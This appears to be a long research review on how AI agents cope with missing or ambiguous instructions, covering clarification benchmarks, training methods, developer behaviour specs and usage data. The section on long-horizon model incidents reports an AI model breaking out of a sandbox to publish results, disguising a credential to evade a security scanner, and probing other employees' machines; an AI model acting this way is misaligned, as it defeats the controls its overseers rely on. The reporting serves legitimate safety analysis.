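On MCP-Atlas, answers to its questions helped Claude Opus 4.5 recover 31 of the 53 points it had lost. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing. How often a model asks also varies by the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro, perhaps because code offers more to inspect and more familiar conventions to follow.

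These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the system prompt for agents that could ask also included the warning "This task may be missing critical information." The gains therefore combine the effects of the answers and the warning, and no condition gave agents the warning without a user to ask.

### How selection affects the drop

The fall from 100% to 47% depends on how the researchers selected the tasks and their altered versions, so it does not estimate how much an ordinary omission lowers scores. They wanted tasks that agents could do with full instructions, so on MCP-Atlas they kept only those that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all passed, which is why the scores start at 100%. Half of the altered versions were included because agents had failed them, which lowers the second score. The researchers also chose the mix of 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent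 and 20 benign versions, and a different mix would have produced a different drop.

Selecting tasks that a model has already solved can make it look worse on a second attempt, even if nothing has changed. Three reference models had each solved all the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, yet they score between 88% and 96% on them with full instructions, presumably because the scores come from fresh runs in which the models failed some of the tasks.

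Choosing tasks because a model failed them can instead overstate the benefit of asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none of the 31 outcome-critical variants without asking and all 69 of the others, so the researchers probably used its own runs to sort them. When it could ask questions, it solved 71% of the outcome-critical variants, which accounts for its entire gain. It might have solved some of those on another attempt without asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same variants without asking, so the missing information was not essential for every model.

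The MCP-Atlas result is more reliable. The five models solved 8% to 14% of its outcome-critical variants without asking and 52% to 76% with asking. Improvements that large in every model are unlikely to be luck, though the warning may have contributed to them. Answers made much less difference on the divergent and benign variants, as expected if agents could often solve those without them.

### The gain from each question

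A model that constantly interrupts its user might recover a lot of information and still be annoying to work with, so the researchers divide the gain in percentage points by the total number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 gained 0.15 points of pass@3 per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, so GPT-5.2 needed about twice as many questions for almost the same improvement. These figures are only useful for comparing models on the same test, because a test with twice as many tasks would need about twice as many questions for the same percentage-point gain, which would halve the gain per question.

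The researchers also varied how they described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A "supervisor" was waiting in a live session to answer questions, while a "busy executive" was not to be disturbed unless guessing would lead to a factual failure. The gains below are increases in the average share of checkpoints passed on MCP-Atlas.

| What the agent was told about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in points | Gain per question |
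|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| Nothing extra | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Busy, but available for questions | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 0.10 |

The benefit per question falls quickly as agents ask more, which the average doesn't show. Compared with the executive condition, the original prompt led to 62 more questions and 6.6 more points, or about 0.11 points per extra question. Compared with the original prompt, the supervisor condition led to 80 more questions but only 2.3 more points, or 0.03 per extra question. The note about the busy executive, which also told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, reduced the number of questions by a third, but the agent missed some useful answers as a result.

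The agents did not always ask the right questions. A model acting as judge flagged 26% of the runs that contained questions for asking too little about the important gaps, and 48% of those that also failed. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of such runs. The most common complaint was that agents put several questions in one message, but this may not be a fault, since a busy user might prefer to answer them all at once.

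### Whether vague wording is worse than missing information

*LHAW* and AM-BENCH seem to disagree about whether missing or unclear information lowers agents' success more. In one spreadsheet task, the full instructions specify a sky-blue header with the colour code #87CEEB. The deleted version says only to change the header's colour, the vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", and the generic version asks for "an appropriate color". When *LHAW* altered tasks from TheAgentCompany in these three ways, Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the deleted versions, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones. *LHAW* suggests that a phrase like "the file" encourages a confident guess, whereas an agent may notice when something is missing altogether. In AM-BENCH, however, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did, for goals, context and constraints alike.

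Differences in design can explain most of this. The three *LHAW* edits affect the same small detail and leave the rest of the task intact. AM-BENCH's versions with missing information often remove much more than its ambiguous versions. For example, an agent told to pick a suitable summary of a file can still get the task right by luck, but an agent given only the file's location has little chance.

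When Huang and colleagues give agents credit for their unanswered questions in AM-BENCH, missing information becomes less harmful than ambiguity for goals. The difference narrows for context but hardly changes for constraints, where agents must follow rules they never saw.

The *LHAW* comparison is limited to one model and 13 original tasks. It appears to come from trials in which the agent had nobody to ask, so noticing a gap could help only if the agent found the answer elsewhere. Deleting details from a task may also leave clues that a real user would not. In the spreadsheet task, removing "horizontally centered" left the odd requirement that all cell values "are in their cells".

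AGENTABSTAIN gives some independent support to the idea that a plain gap is easier to notice, since models did better when a detail was missing than when an instruction had several meanings. But neither comparison separates how much an agent knows from how easily it notices what it doesn't know.

### When an answer still helps

An answer is less useful if the agent has already done most of the work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this using 84 of the *LHAW* tasks. They prevented agents from asking and had a simulated user volunteer the missing information, which separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at asking for it. The user sent a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned" after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the agent normally took with full instructions.

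The table gives pass@3 in percent for the cases with the clearest effects.

| Missing information | Full instructions | Answer at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
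| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal early recovered almost all of the lost performance, but most of that benefit was gone if they learned it 30% of the way through the task. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues argue that the goal affects every later action, while a missing data source affects only the steps that use it, and agents can sometimes find the source by exploring.

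The steep decline for goals is based on 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five combinations. The decline also doesn't appear on SWE-Bench Pro, where learning the goal at the 90% point still raised success by 25 points over never learning it. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint is worse than none, but its results for goals, inputs and constraints on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this. Some of the SWE-Bench Pro repairs took a single action with full instructions, so all five messages came at the same moment, which would make timing seem less important. A late answer may also be easier to use when the work is a code change that the agent can revise.

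On TheAgentCompany, it made little difference when agents learned the goal, because they rarely succeeded anyway. Pass@3 was 11% when they learned it after 10% of the work and 12% when they never learned it. Poor questions are therefore probably not the only reason that answers recovered so little on this benchmark in the main *LHAW* tests.

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves whether to ask in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In *LHAW*, the same three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs on this benchmark. *LHAW* used a different selection of tasks, but its warning about missing information may also explain some of the gap. If so, how often a model asks depends on its instructions.

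### Penalising needless questions as well as missed ones

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) test agents on 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Each task contains three to five "blockers", which are missing details, ambiguities or contradictions that prevent a correct result and that the agent can't resolve by guessing or searching. One database task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The benchmark scores both how many blockers an agent resolves and how relevant its questions are, since scoring only the first would favour an agent that asked about everything.

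Recall is the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that address a blocker. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four out of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

Agents discover many blockers only after they start working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database request but not inspect the database, its recall of blockers fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of these blockers, which complicates the advice to ask early.

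The table shows the results in percent. The first two columns are pass@3.

| Task and model | Full information | Must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 23 | 54 | 32 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 59 | 36 | 45 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 61 | 54 | 58 |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67 | 1 | 27 | 52 | 36 |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 5 | 36 | 48 | 41 |
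| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 30 |

GPT-5.4 asked few questions and missed most of the gaps. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task on average, and about two-thirds of them were irrelevant. Two of the three models had lower recall in programming. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know so many common engineering practices that they are confident in their guesses.

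The low pass rates make the failure to ask look worse than it is, because the agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Suppose a database task has four blockers and Claude resolves each with an independent probability of 0.61. It will resolve all four in about 14% of runs, and will do so at least once in three runs about 36% of the time. That is close to its actual pass@3 of 39%, even though Claude asks about most of the gaps. The benchmark also has no tasks with complete instructions, so it can't measure how often an agent would ask unnecessary questions on such tasks.

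Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. When it had someone to ask, this accounted for 40% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as pursuing the wrong objective or inventing information. There were only 20 such failures, but the behaviour resembles the earlier cases in which models noticed that a question was flawed and still answered it.

Newer models do much better. The highest combined pass@3 in the paper is 29%, for GPT-5.5. By October 2026, the Scale Labs leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 67% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65%. The paper's conclusion that no leading model has the judgement to ask well therefore needs revising. However, these scores measure completed tasks, not how many needless questions the models ask. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, agents are also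 told that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask about anything they can't resolve. Without that instruction, an agent might still guess.

### Why training may discourage questions

A common explanation for why models ask so few questions is that people usually rate only a single reply. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, point out that raters compare possible next replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. A complete answer looks more helpful than a question, even if it assumes the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word such as "football". If raters regularly prefer the answer, the model learns to answer rather than ask.

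They present this as speculation and do not test it directly. Training on completed tasks could have a similar effect. Trinh and colleagues note that ordinary benchmarks score a lucky guess the same as a result based on a clarified request. If nobody in the training environment can answer, asking a question takes time and cannot improve the result.

### Scoring questions by what follows

Zhang and colleagues propose judging a clarifying question by the answers it leads to. They simulate several users who make the same request but expect different answers. Each user replies to the model's question, the model gives a final answer, and the question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. They score a direct answer the same way and favor it in ties, so that the model doesn't ask unnecessarily.

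For example, suppose two of four users mean American football and two mean soccer. A direct answer about soccer satisfies half of them and scores 0.5. Asking which sport they mean scores 1 if the model then answers all four correctly. If it can then answer only the two users who mean soccer correctly, asking also scores 0.5, and the tie goes to the direct answer.

They trained three small models on factual questions, many of them ambiguous. The table gives F1, which here measures how well the models' answers matched what the users expected, on a scale from 0 to 100.

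| Training | How often it asks | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | Never | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Learns from example questions | Always | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Then learns from single-reply ratings | Always | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Or learns from later turns | Always | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, learning from later turns | 56% to 61% | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

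Scoring later turns raised F1 by about four to six points over single-reply ratings from a model trained on human-style preferences. This suggests that single-reply ratings are poor at identifying useful questions. Every option ranked here was a question, so the result does not show that these ratings favour answers over questions.

The improvement is also hard to attribute to resolving ambiguity. With Llama 2, always asking a clarifying question after later-turn training raised F1 over direct answers by 11.4 points on ambiguous questions and 12.9 points on unambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help a model recover the right answer in general. The replies may instead have contained hints, since the simulated user knew the expected answer. They discarded replies that stated it outright, but the remaining replies could still have narrowed down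 the possibilities.

The model that chose whether to ask a clarifying question did so in more than half of cases, but it gained only three or four points over answering directly, roughly a third of the gain from always asking. With Llama 2, the model's choices gave an F1 of 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the same share of questions was picked for clarification at random. Its choices agreed with human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% for random choices. The training evidently improved the clarifying questions more than it improved the model's judgment of when one was needed.

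### Newer training and uncertainty methods

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to teach Qwen3 32B, an open model, when to ask questions. The agent earned 0.3 points for each question that addressed a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks from one field and tested it on 30 others from each field.

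The trained agents resolved more blockers, asked more relevant questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of typical database questions. However, 30 tasks are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

The reward also favors asking questions that are unlikely to be relevant. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 points plus another 0.25 at the end, so asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of being relevant. A busy user would probably want a higher threshold. The method also required people to create and check a list of the gaps in each training task.

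Other methods use the model's uncertainty to decide when to ask. *LHAW* describes one, IntentSim (Zhang and Choi, 2025), which asked about only 10% of ambiguous cases and doubled the gain from clarification, presumably compared with choosing the same number of cases at random. That is far fewer questions than asking in over half of cases, but it was tested on question answering, translation and inference rather than long agent tasks.

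Gulati and colleagues object that existing methods for deciding when to ask treat an answer as equally useful at any point in a task. The *HiL-Bench* reward has the same weakness, since a question earns 0.3 points whether the agent asks before choosing an approach or after building the wrong thing.

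## Reports from systems in use

Whether an agent asks, guesses or keeps to the literal wording also depends on what its developer wants. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave and use it in training. They have also published some evidence of what their agents do in practice. This evidence is less controlled than benchmark results, but most of it comes from tasks that people wanted done.

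### What developers want models to do

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, it should give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. An agent should err on the side of caution to limit the expected harm from mistakes it can't reverse. It should also check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences if the instruction may contain a slip, such as a missing "not".

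The model must never pursue goals that the user's instructions neither state nor logically require, and it must not treat her intent as permission to do whatever it thinks would help her. For example, if she describes trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague. For longer tasks, the model and the user should agree on which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop for approval. The model must stay within these limits even when exceeding them seems to be in her interest.

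In one of the document's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. The approved reply offers to show her the list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. She plainly asked for deletion, so the assistant checks mainly because a mistake would be hard to undo. In another example, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything. The approved reply first lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a budget of $4,000, so the user can correct them before the assistant spends anything.

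OpenAI also wants the model to assume that users have roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. In the terms of Xie and colleagues' account of prompting, the model should rely on its prior unless a mistake would be serious. This works only if the agent notices when that is the case. Ji and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found that the agents they tested were hardly more careful when more was at stake.

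OpenAI has revised the document twice since that version, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules in either revision, though both also refer to minor edits. In March 2026, OpenAI still said that agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world effects.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and says that helpfulness should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions. Anthropic generally prefers developing a model's judgement to giving it strict rules. Rules make a model more predictable and violations easier to identify, but a model that follows them rigidly can do badly in situations nobody anticipated, where judgement adapts better. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense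 where errors would be severe, where judgement may not be reliable enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment.

### Literal and liberal readings

That passage concerns the developer's rules, but a similar trade-off applies to a user's requests. Suppose a user asks an agent to move her drafts into the archive folder, and there is no archive folder. A very literal agent stops, while one that interprets requests more loosely creates the folder, which she would almost certainly want. But the looser agent might also rename the drafts to match her other files, and then she can't find them. She can predict what the literal agent will do from her words, but she has to think of everything herself.

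An agent that reads instructions literally can still be unsafe. If a user tells it to delete everything older than the last release, the literal meaning may include the raw data. And if the request is as ambiguous as "Clean up the project folder", the agent still has to guess or ask.

Users seem to want both precision and fewer interruptions. In its release notes, OpenAI promotes GPT-4.1 (2025) as better than GPT-4o at following instructions precisely, and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) as "delivering what you asked for with less back and forth". A model could reduce back and forth by inferring intent better or just by asking fewer useful questions, and the notes include no measurements that would show which. GPT-5.4 can also show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. The user can then catch a wrong assumption without having to answer a question, if the plan mentions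 the assumption and the user reads it.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, so they are not evidence of how the models actually behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude. The documents are still useful as a standard for judging what an agent did.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

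Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports figures on the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

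Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
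| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But requests for access and approval are also clarifications, and the agent often asks the user to choose between approaches because the user didn't specify one. If all of these are included, clarifications make up 71% of stops.

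These figures show that an agent in ordinary use does ask questions, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the benchmarks. They don't measure whether it asks the right questions, and Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary ones. Anthropic also warns that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often Claude asks. The higher rate on complex tasks may not mean that the agent recognises its own uncertainty, because those tasks also offer more occasions to ask. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

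Users interrupt the agent because something was missing or wrong in roughly 1.6% to 2.9% of turns, if this reason accounts for 32% of interruptions among new and experienced users alike. This is a poor estimate of how often requests leave something out. It may be too high because it includes corrections of the agent's mistakes. But it may also be too low, because users can't correct assumptions they never notice, and they can often wait to add a missing detail in their next message, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

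Experienced users also supervise the agent differently. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Anthropic interprets this increase and experienced users' higher rate of interruption as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. When users don't approve actions in advance, a choice the agent makes without telling them is more likely to take effect before they see it.

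Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that 80% of the calls came from agents with some kind of safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval, and that only 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. This supports the earlier caution against treating the DevOps benchmark as a forecast of accidents. The 80% figure is probably an upper bound, since Claude often overestimated human involvement. And 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions, though some of them may have happened in tests.

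### What usage logs leave out

Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026, partly to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Even a study this large may not reveal how much people leave unsaid, because session logs don't record what users had in mind but didn't type. Researchers can see what was left out only when a user corrects the agent, answers its question or complains about the result.

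No published log study appears to measure how much users leave out of real requests. Researchers could ask a sample of users, before the agent starts, to write down everything they would want a new colleague to know about the task. Comparing these notes with the users' prompts would show what they had omitted, and the logs would show whether the agent inferred the missing information, asked for it or guessed. This method would still miss preferences that users discover only when they see the result.

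### Misreading a limit and disregarding it

An agent that goes beyond what its user authorised may have misread an instruction, broken a limit that nobody stated, or knowingly disregarded one. The result can be the same in each case, so an investigator needs the full instructions and some evidence of how the model interpreted them to tell the cases apart.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes incidents involving an internal model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Staff used it under monitoring, and the company paused access after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had missed. The incidents show that such actions can happen, but readers cannot estimate how often, because OpenAI chose which incidents to describe and does not say how many sessions there were or how many times the model reached a limit and stopped.

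In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to post results to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, should have blocked outside access. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the results.

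The choice of where to post is hard to classify. The word "only" made the limit explicit. The model may have misread the benchmark's instructions as taking priority, or it may have lost track of the original instruction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at retaining instructions on long runs, but does not attribute this incident to forgetting. The choice was wrong either way by OpenAI's own standard. According to the release notes, an October 2025 update to the *Model Spec* lets models give some implicit authority to text returned by their tools, but only if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Publishing results that the user wanted kept on Slack went against the user's intent and was itself an unintended side effect.

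Getting past the sandbox looks more like disregard, because the model spent an hour looking for a way around the barrier and so had evidently noticed it. However, OpenAI does not quote the model's reasoning, so the model may have mistaken the block for a technical fault.

OpenAI adds that earlier models gave up on the public submission because they were less persistent and found no weakness. They had apparently made the same choice between the two instructions, but it did no harm because they couldn't carry it out. A more capable agent can therefore cause harm by making the same mistake, even if it reads instructions no worse than earlier models did. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but couldn't fully undo the mistake, because other participants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries.

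In the clearest case of disregard, the model was working on a problem when it noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions. The solutions were private, but the model tried to retrieve them from the system that evaluated submissions. A security scanner detected a login credential and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the credential and wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get around the scanner.

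Better reading comprehension would not have prevented the second attempt, because the model identified the limit and worked around it. The first attempt is less clear, because OpenAI does not report whether the instructions prohibited looking at other systems' solutions, although most people would probably take "private" as a sufficient warning. The model told the user what it was doing, so claim (c), that a model picks a reading without saying so, does not describe the incident. The second attempt resembles the benchmark cases in which a model mentioned a flaw in a task and carried on, except that here the model was overriding a control.

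### Smaller oversteps

After adding new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. A new monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session, helped catch considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI gives no figure for the improvement, but judged the missed actions to be of low severity.

In one of these, a computing resource the model had noticed earlier was no longer there. The model began exploring its user's other machines and tried, without success, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI says the model had no good reason to do this. This is most likely a case of an unstated limit, in which the model treated access as permission, as agents often did in AM-BENCH. But OpenAI does not report what instructions the model had about other machines, so this classification can't be confirmed.

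In another run, the model had many stuck processes and issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run. The model had probably understood the problem but chosen far too broad a remedy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* classes such mistakes as execution errors, separate from misunderstandings of the task. If the command had succeeded, Ji and colleagues would have counted it as a scope violation, which was common among the agents they tested. It is unclear whether it also broke a limit the model had been given, because OpenAI does not describe the instructions for this run either.

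OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks that followed. By then it had trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, written new tests based on the incidents and added the monitor. Because OpenAI made these changes together, we can't tell from the improvement how much of the earlier trouble came from the model forgetting instructions.

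Forgetting makes such incidents harder to classify. When a ChatGPT conversation is too long for the model to process, the system leaves part of it out, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts are still available to the model. A model that breaks a limit stated in an omitted part has not misread or disregarded it, though the user would reasonably think so. To distinguish these cases, a developer would need to publish the original instructions, the part of them still available to the model when it acted, and the model's reasoning at that point.

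## What the evidence implies for delegating open-ended work

Someone handing work to an agent has to decide how far to trust it without that kind of record. Test scores are a limited guide for open-ended work, which often has neither the complete instructions nor the software-checkable results that most tests rely on.

### Why test scores overstate reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon. This is how long a human expert needs for tasks on which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test tasks are self-contained and well-specified to be fair to both agents and people, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project.

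*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) rates METR's longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as a changing environment, a limited resource and a fair chance of an irreversible mistake. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks of similar length, success fell by roughly eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. If that trend continued, success would be about 47 percentage points lower at a score of 9 than at 3.2, but the study included no tasks messy enough to test this.

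The messiness score combines unclear instructions with other difficulties, so it can't show how much each contributes. The researchers also picked factors they expected to trouble current models, which probably exaggerates the effect. Even so, success on tasks under an hour rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

Missing context slows people down too. One task in METR's own code was to write simple comments in ten files. The code's maintainers took less than five minutes, but a contractor who didn't know the code needed more than an hour and a half. Models failed the task in all 30 attempts.

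Automatic scoring adds to the problem. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real changes to two large open-source projects, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original changes. One of the issues describes a text-slicing function in some detail but doesn't mention tests or documentation, which a regular contributor would know to add. These projects have high standards, so agents may do better elsewhere.

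In a larger comparison by METR (2026), four project maintainers reviewed 296 code changes by five models on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had adopted). The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes under automatic scoring to about 8 minutes under the maintainers' judgement.

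Some of the rejected changes did not fix the original problem, and others only broke the project's conventions. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit, because the models had one attempt without feedback, and better prompting might resolve many of the complaints.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when models designed AI evaluations, METR staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks test judgement as well as how well models read instructions.

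Tests can also understate what agents can do. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of an agent that could do a task but fails because a website shows it a CAPTCHA. For open-ended work, though, most of the evidence suggests that tests overstate agents' abilities.

### What models fill in without being told

Stronger models may need less instruction because they infer more. Kwa and colleagues describe a task to find the tallest building in the world in 1972. GPT-4o once looked only at buildings completed that year, while o1-preview correctly included older ones.

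In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if more than 98% of a model's outputs met it.

By that standard, the three models tested guessed 41.1% of the unstated requirements. The reasoning model, o3-mini, guessed 44.7%. Models did best on format requirements (70.7%) and worst on those that apply only under certain conditions (22.9%), such as warning travellers about the weather.

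The 98% threshold is strict, since a model that meets a requirement nine times out of ten gets no credit. Some of the requirements were probably matters of taste, because a requirement counted as important if only one of three annotators considered it so. It is also unclear how much of the guessing is inference about a particular user. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have trained common format preferences into the models, in which case a model can satisfy the user just by doing what suits most people.

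The guesses were also unstable. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. GPT-4o, for example, became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text between its May and August 2024 versions. A user with a single request can check the reply and try again, but an agent that runs every week may start doing the job differently after an update.

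Stating every requirement can also backfire, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. Models met about 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but when a prompt stated 19 together, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. For Llama, software that chose which requirements to state improved results by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Newer models may handle long lists better. Still, it makes sense to prioritize stating the requirements a model is unlikely to guess, and to recheck whether it meets the unstated ones whenever the model changes.

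### When a question is worth asking

An agent that is unsure of a request can act on its best reading or ask. Let p be the chance that its reading is wrong and L the loss if it acts on a wrong one. Let q be the chance that an answer would correct the mistake, and c the cost of asking, including the wait. Acting immediately has an expected loss of p × L. Asking costs c and leaves an expected loss of p × (1 − q) × L, since some answers won't help. Asking is therefore better when

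c + p × (1 − q) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × q × L > c.

*LHAW* describes the same idea in words and includes lost trust among the downsides of asking, but leaves a formal rule to future work. The table uses made-up losses for the folder example, with c = 10 minutes and q = 0.8. The agent should ask when p is above c ÷ (q × L).

| What a wrong reading leads to | L in minutes | Ask if p is above |
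|---|---|---|
| Files in the wrong subfolder, noticed at once | 15 | 83% |
| A report built on the wrong files | 120 | 10% |
| Raw data in a bin that empties after a month | 614 | 2% |
| Raw data deleted for good | 6,000 | 0.2% |

The action in the third row is reversible, which makes it safer but not risk-free. If the user notices in time, she can restore the data in 15 minutes. If there is a 10% chance that she doesn't, the expected loss is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 6,000, or about 614 minutes. Moving the files to the bin instead of deleting them reduces the expected loss by a factor of about ten, and a reminder before the bin empties would reduce it further.

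By this rule, many agents ask too few questions. In the DevOps tests, when a description fitted several objects, about three-quarters of the actions hit a wrong target. With p = 0.75, a ten-minute question is worth asking whenever a mistake would waste more than about 17 minutes.

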